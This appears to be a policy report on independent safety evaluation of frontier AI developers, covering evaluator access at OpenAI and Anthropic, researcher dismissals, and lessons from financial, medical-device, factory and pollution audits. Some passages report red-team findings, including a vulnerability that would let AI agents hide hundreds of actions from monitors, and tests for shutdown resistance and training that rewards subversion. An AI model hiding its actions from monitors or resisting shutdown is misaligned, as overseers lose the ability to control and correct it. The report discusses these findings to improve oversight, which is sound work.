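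METR replies that it still stands by its conclusions. Its openness about these choices makes that easier to believe, and nothing published suggests that it changed a main finding to please a company. But readers have to take its word on which claims were unimportant. Even an evaluator with more money would need the company's permission to come back. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

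### What OpenAI promised and what it gave

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

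OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under assessment.

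Ahmad's point is partly right. To test whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs training data, reward records and intermediate versions of the model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get them. It could learn more from these than from a year of reading Slack. Training data can also show whether good behaviour on a test is misleading. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who says that only such access can establish whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of shutdown resistance.

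But an approved list of staff is poorly suited to finding faults that OpenAI doesn't already know about. OpenAI wouldn't know to nominate an engineer who noticed something odd last week and told only a colleague. The METR researchers at Anthropic have a better chance of hearing about a similar observation there, because Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them freely. Apollo itself calls the pilot a first step and argues that independent evaluation needs employee-level access.

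OpenAI also acknowledges that METR's remit is narrower than METR proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but the first phase covers a single training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, so the restriction limits the result's coverage more than its rigour.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

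OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with the outside researcher to disappear. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

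The researchers call the stated reason a pretext, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak writes that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing the company's intellectual property. All three had pushed for more cooperation on safety and warned that new model designs could be harder to monitor. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they fear the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from speaking openly.

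The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI hasn't described the information at issue, and could hardly describe it in detail if it is as secret as the company believes.

Either account is bad for evaluators who rely on interviews. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outsiders will probably say less to Apollo, whether or not those colleagues broke a rule. A written rule on what staff may share with an assessor would help, as would a promise not to punish anyone who follows it.

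The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR and retreat from its pledge. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on X that it remained committed to outside evaluators. In November it signed a new agreement with METR, but all three researchers consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise, and they are right about access.

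### Results by December 2026

The newest arrangements are too recent to judge by what they have found. By 23 November, METR's *Updates* listed two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November. It listed nothing from the agreement with OpenAI, which had been signed a week before 23 November. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk reports, before its researchers had employee-like access, so the new reviews don't by themselves show what the extra access added. Even if Apollo started on the day OpenAI signed, its four months would run until mid-March 2027.

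The summer pilot at OpenAI is the closest thing to a completed test of embedding evaluators there. In three weeks, two people found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. At the $40,000 a month assumed earlier for a specialist, their time cost about $55,000. OpenAI gained a lot for a small burden, while outsiders received a summary with undisclosed redactions and OpenAI's statement that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified that statement. Sending the same two people back for a few days to attack the repaired system, and letting them publish the result, would give outsiders considerably more assurance at very little extra cost.

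## What happened where other industries added, repeated or merged audits?

Outside checks of frontier AI developers are too new to show what happens when checks multiply, but other industries have decades of experience. France makes listed companies hire two auditors, and the United States added an audit of internal controls to the audit of company accounts. Medical device regulators in five countries agreed to share a single audit, while clothing brands each sent their own auditors to the same factories.

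### Two auditors for one company

France has required joint audits since 1966, according to Velte's (2017) research review. In a joint audit, two independent firms divide the work, review each other's conclusions and sign one opinion. The second firm repeats only part of the first firm's work, so a joint audit should cost less than two full audits.

Denmark had a similar rule until 1 January 2005, as Thinggaard and Kiertzner note in a study of Danish audit fees. Since then, a second auditor has been voluntary for listed companies. This let researchers see what companies lose when they drop an auditor.

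*Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied listed Danish companies outside finance from 2002 to 2010. Companies with two auditors paid higher fees, but the study found no significant link between having two auditors and the quality of the accounts.

They measured quality by abnormal accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its business brought in, and much of that difference depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Researchers predict a normal level from facts such as the company's sales and equipment, and treat the rest as a sign that managers may have adjusted the profit:

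abnormal accruals = (profit − operating cash flow) − expected accruals

If a company reports a profit of $100 million but takes in $70 million in cash, its accruals are $30 million. If similar companies would have $22 million in accruals, the other $8 million is abnormal. It might reflect manipulation or an unusual business. Abnormal accruals are thus a noisy measure of what auditors missed, and a second auditor could catch some serious errors without visibly changing average abnormal accruals.

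The Danish comparison has other weaknesses. Denmark has few listed companies, so a modest improvement in quality could easily be missed. The companies that kept two auditors after 2005 chose to do so, and may have differed from the rest. Listed companies across the EU also moved to new accounting standards in 2005, which could have changed their accruals regardless of who audited them. Even the fee result is uncertain, because some of the discounts companies got when they switched to one auditor seem to have come from bargaining and may not have lasted.

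Other research is more favourable to joint audits. Velte's review concludes that they appear to have a significant effect on audit quality as well as cost. In Sweden, where a second auditor is voluntary, companies with two have tended to publish more cautious accounts and pay more for their audits. But cautious companies may be more likely to hire a second auditor. This is less of a problem for the Danish study, because the law required every listed company to have two auditors during the first three years the study covers.

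A second auditor definitely costs more, and the benefit is either small or hard to measure. That is roughly what to expect if two firms with similar training read the same ledgers.

In 2010 the European Commission suggested joint audits that would pair one of the four dominant accounting firms with a smaller one, partly to make the market less dependent on the big four. Velte reports that the EU's 2014 reform did not make joint audits compulsory. Such pairing might suit frontier AI, where there are few experienced evaluators and a new firm could learn by working beside METR. The developer would pay more for several years, but most of the benefit would go to whoever needed an evaluator later.

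### An audit of the controls

In the American example, the same auditor took on a new question. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that two people approve each large payment. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls and give its own opinion of them, which accountants call an attestation.

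Smaller and recently listed companies are exempt from the attestation, but their managers must still do the assessment. Researchers can therefore compare companies with and without the attestation.

The attestation is expensive, but it costs much less than the audit it accompanies. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied 98 companies that lost their exemption (*Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, 2025). Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a rehearsal, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. Auditors don't charge separately for the attestation, so part of these increases may have had other causes, such as company growth.

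The company's own work can cost more than the auditor's, though one biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would add $500,000 to its audit fees and $400,000 to its internal costs. Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* reports that the chief executive of Arcutis, which develops treatments for skin diseases, told Congress the company had spent $11 million on section 404(b) since its founding in 2016. Allen (2025) told the same hearing that the requirement may also reduce both investment in innovation and the results of that innovation at young companies of any size.

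Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are one way to start judging what the money buys. The SEC, the American securities regulator, compiled the figures below in 2026.

| Type of company | Does the auditor attest to the controls? | Managers report ineffective controls, 2021–2024 | Company restates because of a material error, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | Yes | 5.2% | 1.6% |
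| Mid-sized | Yes, unless recently listed | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| Smaller | No | 41.8% | 5.4% |
| Recently listed | No | Included above | 14.7% |

The percentages are yearly averages, and the restatement figures for the first three rows leave out recently listed companies. Some of the differences come from the companies themselves rather than the attestation, since large companies have better finance departments and companies with almost no revenue have little to misstate. The figure for recently listed companies is high mainly because the SEC's staff clarified one accounting rule in 2021, which led many shell companies to correct their accounts. By 2023 the figure was 7.9%.

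Exempt companies also take longer to fix weaknesses. Of the smaller companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024, 69% had reported them for four years in a row, compared with 30% of the mid-sized companies and 11% of the largest. An auditor who returns each year may push managers to fix weaknesses, but large companies can also afford to fix them sooner.

### Two studies of exempt companies

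Two studies tried to separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of company size, and they disagree.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of these companies had weak controls that they failed to disclose. They lost $719 million in operating performance by leaving the weaknesses in place, nearly twice what all exempt companies together had saved. Their share prices also fell later than they would have if investors had known about the weaknesses, and the researchers put this delayed fall at $935 million. The two losses shouldn't be added together, because much of the $935 million is a transfer from people who paid too much for the shares to people who sold before the fall.

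Every exempt company saved on fees, but the losses fell only on shareholders of companies that misreported their controls. A survey of exempt companies would therefore find most of them happy with the exemption, even if it did more harm than good overall.

*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* examines the SEC's 2020 decision to exempt many companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared changes at the newly exempt companies with changes over the same period at companies just above the limit. If both groups faced the same economy and accounting rules, any difference between those changes should come from the exemption. The researchers found no evidence that control weaknesses, misstatements or abnormal accruals increased.

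Both studies could be right. The first covers years when many exempt companies had never had an attestation. Many of the companies in the second had recently had one and probably kept the controls it had helped them build. An attestation may also add less than it once did because ordinary audits have improved. According to the SEC, auditors now have to consider a company's controls even when they don't give an opinion on them.

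According to the SEC, under 6% of exempt companies voluntarily bought an attestation in 2024. McCallen and colleagues take such low demand as a sign that companies don't think the attestation is worth its price. But a company has little reason to consider the benefit to investors in general, or to pay for a check that might embarrass its managers.

### Agreement between managers and auditors

Representative Ann Wagner, who chairs the House subcommittee that held the 2025 hearing, called the attestation "a duplicative audit", according to PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets*. SEC data support her claim. Across all the companies and years for which the agency had both opinions, it found only two cases in which the auditor and the managers disagreed about whether the controls worked.

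The auditor may still contribute despite this near-perfect agreement, because managers learn what the auditor has found before they publish their own assessment. If they repair a weakness before the end of the year, neither needs to report it. Managers who know that an auditor is coming may also fix problems in advance. Outsiders would need to see the managers' first draft to know how much the auditor contributed. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report gave them something close to this with its before-and-after counts of issues.

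The attestation doesn't duplicate the ordinary audit either, since the auditor has to test controls that an audit of the accounts alone would not normally cover. The same firm does both, which is probably why the attestation adds 13% to the bill rather than something closer to 100%.

The attestation also misses a lot. A 2023 study that GAO cites looked at companies that later had to restate their accounts. In 34% of cases, the auditor had warned of bad controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. In the other 66%, the auditor had approved the controls and revised that opinion only after the problem became public. That is more than twice the 30% miss rate in the invented examples earlier, but it isn't quite a true miss rate. Accounts can be wrong even when the controls are sound, or as Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware told Congress, "compliance is not the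 same as accuracy". The study also leaves out errors that the attestation prevented, because they never led to a restatement.

Investors nevertheless seem to value the auditor's opinion. The SEC cites research on companies that had disclosed weak controls and then received a clean opinion. The return that investors demanded for holding the shares fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average around the announcement. For a company worth $1 billion, this would be worth far more than a $219,000 fee, though part of the fall was presumably a response to the companies fixing their controls.

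In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt about 60% of the companies that still need an attestation, arguing that they represent only around 6% of the market's value and that analysts already watch many of them closely. George Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that Congress meant the lighter rules for new companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make them the permanent default for about 81% of companies. According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), final rules should arrive in early 2027. If the SEC adopts them, researchers will have a much larger group of newly exempt companies to study.

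### One audit for five regulators

A company that sold pacemakers in several countries used to have the same factory inspected separately for each country's regulator. In 2012 an international forum of device regulators set up a working group to deal with these repeated audits, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. That group's work led to the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which now covers Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States.

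The manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have approved, which examines the manufacturer's quality system against the international standard ISO 13485 and the extra requirements of each country where the manufacturer sells. All the regulators can then use the same report. The certification company BSI, which sells these audits, describes a three-year cycle with a full audit at the start, a lighter one in each of the next two years, and a re-audit in the third.

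Each regulator still decides which devices can go on sale in its country and can investigate when a device injures someone. The regulators also examine the auditing organisations together. The American regulator, the FDA, accepts the shared report in place of its routine inspections, but not in place of those prompted by a suspected problem or some of those it makes before approving a high-risk device. Some other countries' regulators only observe the program and, according to the FDA, don't use its reports to replace or supplement their own checks.

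BSI says the Medical Device Single Audit Program avoids "multiple, overlapping audits". On the FDA's web page, *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, one participant reports fewer audits and less disruption. Neither says how many days or dollars the program saves, and both have a reason to promote it.

How much a manufacturer saves depends on where it sells. If a separate audit for each country takes four days and a combined audit takes eight, because it includes every country's extra questions, a manufacturer that sells in all five countries would go from 20 days to eight. One that sells in two would save no time. One that sells only in the United States could be worse off, because FDA inspectors don't charge for routine visits and might not come every year, while the shared program requires a paid audit annually.

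This may be why manufacturers were slow to join. Midway through the pilot, the regulators reported that low participation was the main problem, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Canada later made the program compulsory for most devices sold there.

No one knows whether the merged audit protects patients as well as separate audits do. An obvious test would be to compare recalls and injuries for manufacturers inside and outside the program, but outside researchers can't easily do this because, according to the FDA, the regulators don't publish a list of participants. Anyone who sets up a shared audit for AI developers could avoid this problem by publishing such a list from the start.

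Aviation regulators also rely on one another's checks, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk. Many countries approved the aircraft largely by accepting the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification. The American agency had delegated so much work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts, as Brundage and colleagues report, so much of the other regulators' confidence also rested on the manufacturer's work. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who represented the agency felt undue pressure from management. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

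A merged audit therefore needs to be better than each of the audits it replaces, because all the regulators rely on one auditor and miss any fault that auditor misses. The separate audits probably missed many of the same faults anyway, but some of the days saved could still be used to make the merged audit more thorough.

### Many audits of one factory

Since the 1990s, clothing brands have sent social auditors to their suppliers to check pay, working hours, child labour and fire exits. Each brand tends to have its own code of conduct and choose its own auditor, so a factory that supplies ten brands may have to show the same payroll records to ten teams. People in the industry call this audit fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from factory managers and from groups that promote shared audits, and it is stronger evidence that the burden exists than of how large it is.

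Repetition can also make the audits worse. After a few visits, managers know which records auditors request and what they ask workers. Some factories have kept a second set of time sheets for auditors and coached workers on their answers. Further audits by the same method then mainly test how well the factory has prepared.

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The building's owner had added floors without proper permission. Social auditors had visited at least two of the factories inside, but their audits dealt with working conditions and didn't include an engineering assessment of the building, so repeating them would not have made the collapse less likely.

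Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before, and an engineer who saw them said the building was unsafe. The engineer had the right expertise and found in one visit what the social audits had not looked for, but managers still ordered people back to work.

Within weeks, brands and trade unions signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The brands agreed to share one team of engineers, to let it publish its findings, and to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. The engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories and found tens of thousands of hazards. Some buildings were so weak that people had to leave them at once.

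These results are impressive, but they don't show that sharing an inspection makes it more effective. The Accord changed the scope of inspections, the inspectors, the publicity and the penalties all at once, and no comparable group of factories went without it. The change in scope was probably essential, because a shared social audit would also have missed the structural hazards. The binding promise to stop buying probably accounts for many of the repairs.

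Another shared scheme, the Social & Labor Convergence Program, is closer to ordinary social audits. A factory fills in one standard questionnaire, an outside verifier checks the answers on site, and each brand judges the same data by its own code. The program publishes estimates of the money this saves, but they deserve some caution because it produced them itself. The saving also depends on the brands, since one that reads the shared report and still sends its own auditor adds to the burden.

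### What carries over to AI

Each of these cases has a rough counterpart among the checks that AI developers face.

| Other industry | Closest case in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two auditors for one set of accounts | Separate Illinois and federal audits of the same framework | The accounting studies measure everyday choices, not rare disasters |
| Audit of internal controls | The assessment of internal controls in the Illinois audit | Accountants have agreed for years on what a good control is |
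| One device audit for five regulators | One model evaluation for the EU, CAISI and AISI | There is no AI counterpart to ISO 13485 detailed enough to audit against |
| Separate factory audits for each brand | Tests of one model by several evaluators | A brand can change factories more easily than most customers can change frontier developers |

The lesson that carries over best to AI is that adding a question to an audit costs less when the auditor already knows the company. Illinois has in effect followed the American accounting model by including internal controls in the yearly audit, whereas a separate federal auditor for the same framework would be closer to the Danish model. The lesson of the Rana Plaza case should carry over too, because it depends more on logic than on anything specific to the clothing industry.

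The device regulators' success is harder to copy. They could share an audit because they already agreed on most of what makes a good quality system. If the EU, the US and the UK each wanted a different test for biological risk, a shared evaluation would have to include all three, and might not be much shorter than three separate ones. AI also changes faster. A pacemaker factory will usually look much the same at the next yearly visit, but a frontier developer may have released several models and rebuilt its safeguards by then.

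The accounting evidence also concerns mostly honest mistakes. According to figures cited by GAO, only about 3% of restatements from 2013 to 2022 involved fraud. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the history of financial auditing that audits are weak at detecting deliberate deception, and that an AI audit should either openly exclude deception from its scope or include unusually deep access. A study that finds no benefit from a second auditor at honest companies is therefore weak evidence about whether a second team would catch a developer that was hiding something.

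A missed problem could also do more harm in frontier AI than in accounting. A company that finds an error in last year's accounts can publish corrected ones, but the harm from an engineered pandemic could not be reversed. An extra check that isn't worthwhile in accounting could therefore be worthwhile for frontier AI, if it might find something the other checks would miss.

It will be much harder to learn from experience in AI. Around 630 companies fall in the SEC's mid-sized group, excluding those recently listed, and about 30 of them (4.8%) restate their accounts each year because of a material error. If a new rule halved that number, researchers would notice within a year or two. If there were six frontier developers, each with a 5% chance per year of a serious safety failure, one would expect three failures over ten years without a new audit, and one or two if the audit halved the risk.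 But even if the audit did nothing, there would be about a 19% chance of seeing no more than one failure, so a regulator could easily mistake luck for an effect of the audit.

Waiting for disasters is thus a poor and dangerous way to find out which AI audits work. Brundage and colleagues point out that people in aviation and nuclear power learn a great deal from near misses, which are far more common than accidents. Experiments with planted faults, such as *AuditBench*, are another source of evidence, one that a regulator of factories or company accounts could rarely use.

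## Does checking the auditors do more than adding auditors?

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and the auditor has a reason to be lenient if it wants next year's contract. If one in five licensed auditors would approve a weak safety framework, a developer that picks an auditor at random has a 20% chance of getting a lenient one. The chance of finding at least one rises to 49% if the developer can sound out three auditors before signing, and to 89% if it can sound out ten.

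A larger market can therefore make audits less reliable when developers choose their own auditors, even though it brings in more expertise. If someone else assigns the auditor at random, the chance of getting a lenient one stays at 20% however many auditors there are.

Checking the work of existing auditors might do more than hiring additional ones. The best evidence comes from factories in India.

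### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for about half of a group of factories.

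The old system had strict rules. The regulator certified every audit team, recertified it every two years, and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while the work at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

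The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
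- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to these rechecks.

To set the accuracy pay, the researchers subtracted each recheck reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the rechecks. This put all the pollutants on one scale, so the researchers could average the differences into one score per auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

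False reporting was common under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but rechecks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut this to about 5%, though a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit.

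Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading under the new one, so the arrival of more honest auditors can't explain the improvement.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom closed a factory slightly over the limit but usually threatened or cut off one more than ten times over, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. The size of the effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

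The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits. They acknowledge that these figures rest on strong assumptions, especially about how much harm the pollution does.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show which of the four changes worked, because every factory under the new system got all of them. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Rechecks do little to deter auditors if a reputation for leniency still wins them business, and random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the measurements. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings.

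The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus made them more honest, but the researchers did not choose at random who got it. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked at an old-system factory also reported more accurately at such factories, perhaps because they now expected more rechecks there. The experiment does not isolate the effect of random assignment.

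Gujarat's auditors also spent only about three days a year at each factory, so they had little time to make friends. Evaluators embedded in an AI company stay for months. In Krywko's article, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo worries about auditors who enjoy Friday drinks with the staff. The Gujarat results show that pay and rechecks can affect auditors' honesty, but not that they would outweigh months of friendship.

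### Doubling the inspections

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat that added visits by the regulator's own inspectors. It covered 960 factories, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The researchers assigned the extra inspections at random, and the 481 factories in the treatment group received more than twice as many inspections as the rest.

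Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that the extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. They suspect that random visits went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half the factories less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

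The audit reform's clearest achievement was to give the regulator more accurate information. Like the extra inspections, it hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limit. The extra inspectors also did not work for the factories, so they did not have the auditors' conflict of interest. For both reasons, the comparison does not show that checking auditors works better than adding inspectors.

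The two experiments suggest different ways to choose whom to visit. An inspector looking for pollution should go where it is likely, while someone rechecking auditors should choose at least some audits at random, so that no auditor can rule out being checked.

Gujarat has since adopted much of the reform. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that new guidelines in 2015 required auditors to be randomly assigned, and a grant report on Grantome adds that the state began paying for audits centrally.

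### Inspections of American audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a purer test of checking auditors, because American companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Its inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), firms with at least 100 listed clients, in practice six, get an inspection and a public report every year.

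In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett studied the start of this regime. Oversight reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspectors got to that auditor. According to IGM, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the researchers used these differences to compare companies already under the regime with those not yet under it.

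If investors trust a company's accounts more, a surprisingly high profit should raise its share price more. Researchers found that investors did react more strongly to unexpected profits once oversight of auditors began, and that trading around annual reports also increased.

Oversight thus seems to have raised investors' confidence. But investors might trust audits more because the audits improved or because investors expected them to improve, and the study doesn't directly count the errors auditors caught.

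Inspections are also expensive in total. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million, mostly from fees on listed companies and brokers, and audit firms spend their own time on inspections too. This is affordable when thousands of companies share the cost. An AI overseer would be much smaller, but only a handful of developers would share its fixed costs.

An overseer can become lenient too. CLS Blue Sky Blog credits the pressure of inspections with substantial improvements in audits since 2002, but asks whether the SEC or the PCAOB's new board is now trying to dilute the findings about the largest firms. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, because better inspection results could come from better audits or more lenient inspectors.

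### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into investments and paid agencies to rate these investments. The US government had recognised the agencies, and many investors relied on their ratings.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, uses credit rating agencies as a warning for AI. If one agency's staff doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor, so having more agencies gave banks more chances to find a lenient one. An agency that refused the top rating lost business at once, whereas the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened its survival.

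Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that fit this explanation. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged investments more accurately than the team that issued the ratings, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by those companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

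The agencies badly underestimated how many home loans could fail at once, so payment was probably not the only cause. An honest second agency with the same assumption would have made the same mistake, and an overseer that only checked whether agencies followed their own methods would have missed it.

### The debate over licensed AI assessors

Scholl was responding to Andrew Freedman, head of the AI governance nonprofit Fathom. As Scholl describes the proposal, the government would set standards for outcomes and license independent verifiers to certify developers. Developers that volunteered would get some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that failed to ensure that developers met the standards could lose its licence. Freedman hopes this would "insulate the facts" from politics. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a similar proposal in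 2023, in which private regulators could also impose meaningful penalties on developers.

Scholl objects that the organisations would compete on speed and cost and do only the minimum the government required. Some customers might prefer a developer with a lax assessor, because they would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe. Assigning assessors at random could stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing.

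The old system in Gujarat supports Scholl's main objection. The government certified those auditors and could strike them off, but they still sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements. The threat of losing a licence does little if nobody checks the work. It may do even less in AI. Anyone with the right equipment can re-measure a factory's smoke within days, but a lenient AI assessor could go for years without a catastrophe that exposed it.

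Scholl's point about random assignment is only partly right. Gujarat's auditors no longer competed for clients, but they still competed for accuracy bonuses. An AI regulator could similarly give more work to assessors who found more of the planted faults. However, the Gujarat bonus rewarded agreement with a standard measurement, so an AI assessor who invented a better test and found a danger that the recheck missed would lose money under the same formula. Accuracy bonuses therefore suit settled tasks, such as checking copying logs against approvals, better than the new kinds of testing that Freedman wants to encourage.

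The evidence from Gujarat gives mixed support to Freedman's hope of separating facts from politics. More accurate readings helped, but factories cleaned up only where the regulator was likely to punish them, so someone still had to decide what to do about the facts. Scholl points out that vaccines are safe and still politically contested, but accurate findings are no less useful to officials willing to act on them.

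The Gujarat results also support Hadfield and Clark's emphasis on penalties. But a private regulator might hesitate to fine a developer that could move to a competitor. The rating agencies too often gave top ratings that they could have refused. It would be safer to leave penalties to a public authority that the developer can't replace.

The small number of frontier developers makes the payment problem worse. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An assessor with six equal clients would get about 17% from each, which is above either threshold. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence. An insurer would want an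 accurate estimate of risk, but only for losses up to the limit of its policy. A levy paid into a public fund is closest to what Gujarat tested.

### Rechecking a sample or auditing everyone twice

In Gujarat, a second full audit of a textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Rechecking a fifth of the readings should cost roughly 8,000 rupees per factory, if the cost is proportional to the number of readings.

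The same comparison can be made for AI developers, using the invented audit costs from earlier. Six developers each have one audit a year, and each additional audit costs $1 million if the second auditor can use the evidence already prepared. One auditor is the dishonest one from the earlier example, who found 14 unapproved copies of the weights among 200 and reported none.

| Scheme | Yearly cost for all six developers | Chance of exposing the false report |
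|---|---|---|
| Repeat every audit in full | $6 million | 100% |
| Repeat one randomly chosen audit in five, in full | $1.2 million on average | 20% |
| Recheck a random tenth of the entries in every audit | About $0.6 million | About 78% |

Repeating every audit would cost $18 million if each developer had to prepare new evidence. All three chances assume that the developer doesn't choose the second team. Rechecking part of every audit is by far the best value for this kind of false report, though rechecking a tenth of the entries may well take more than a tenth of the work.

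Whether a recheck deters a dishonest auditor also depends on the penalty. If *G* is what the auditor gains from a false report, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is what exposure costs the auditor, lying doesn't pay when

*pL* > *G*

Suppose a false report lets an auditor keep a contract worth $1 million in profit. To deter the auditor, a penalty must exceed about $1.3 million if the chance of exposure is 78%, and $5 million if it is 20%. According to Scholl, the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000. That fine would not deter this auditor even if exposure were certain, but losing several years of work might.

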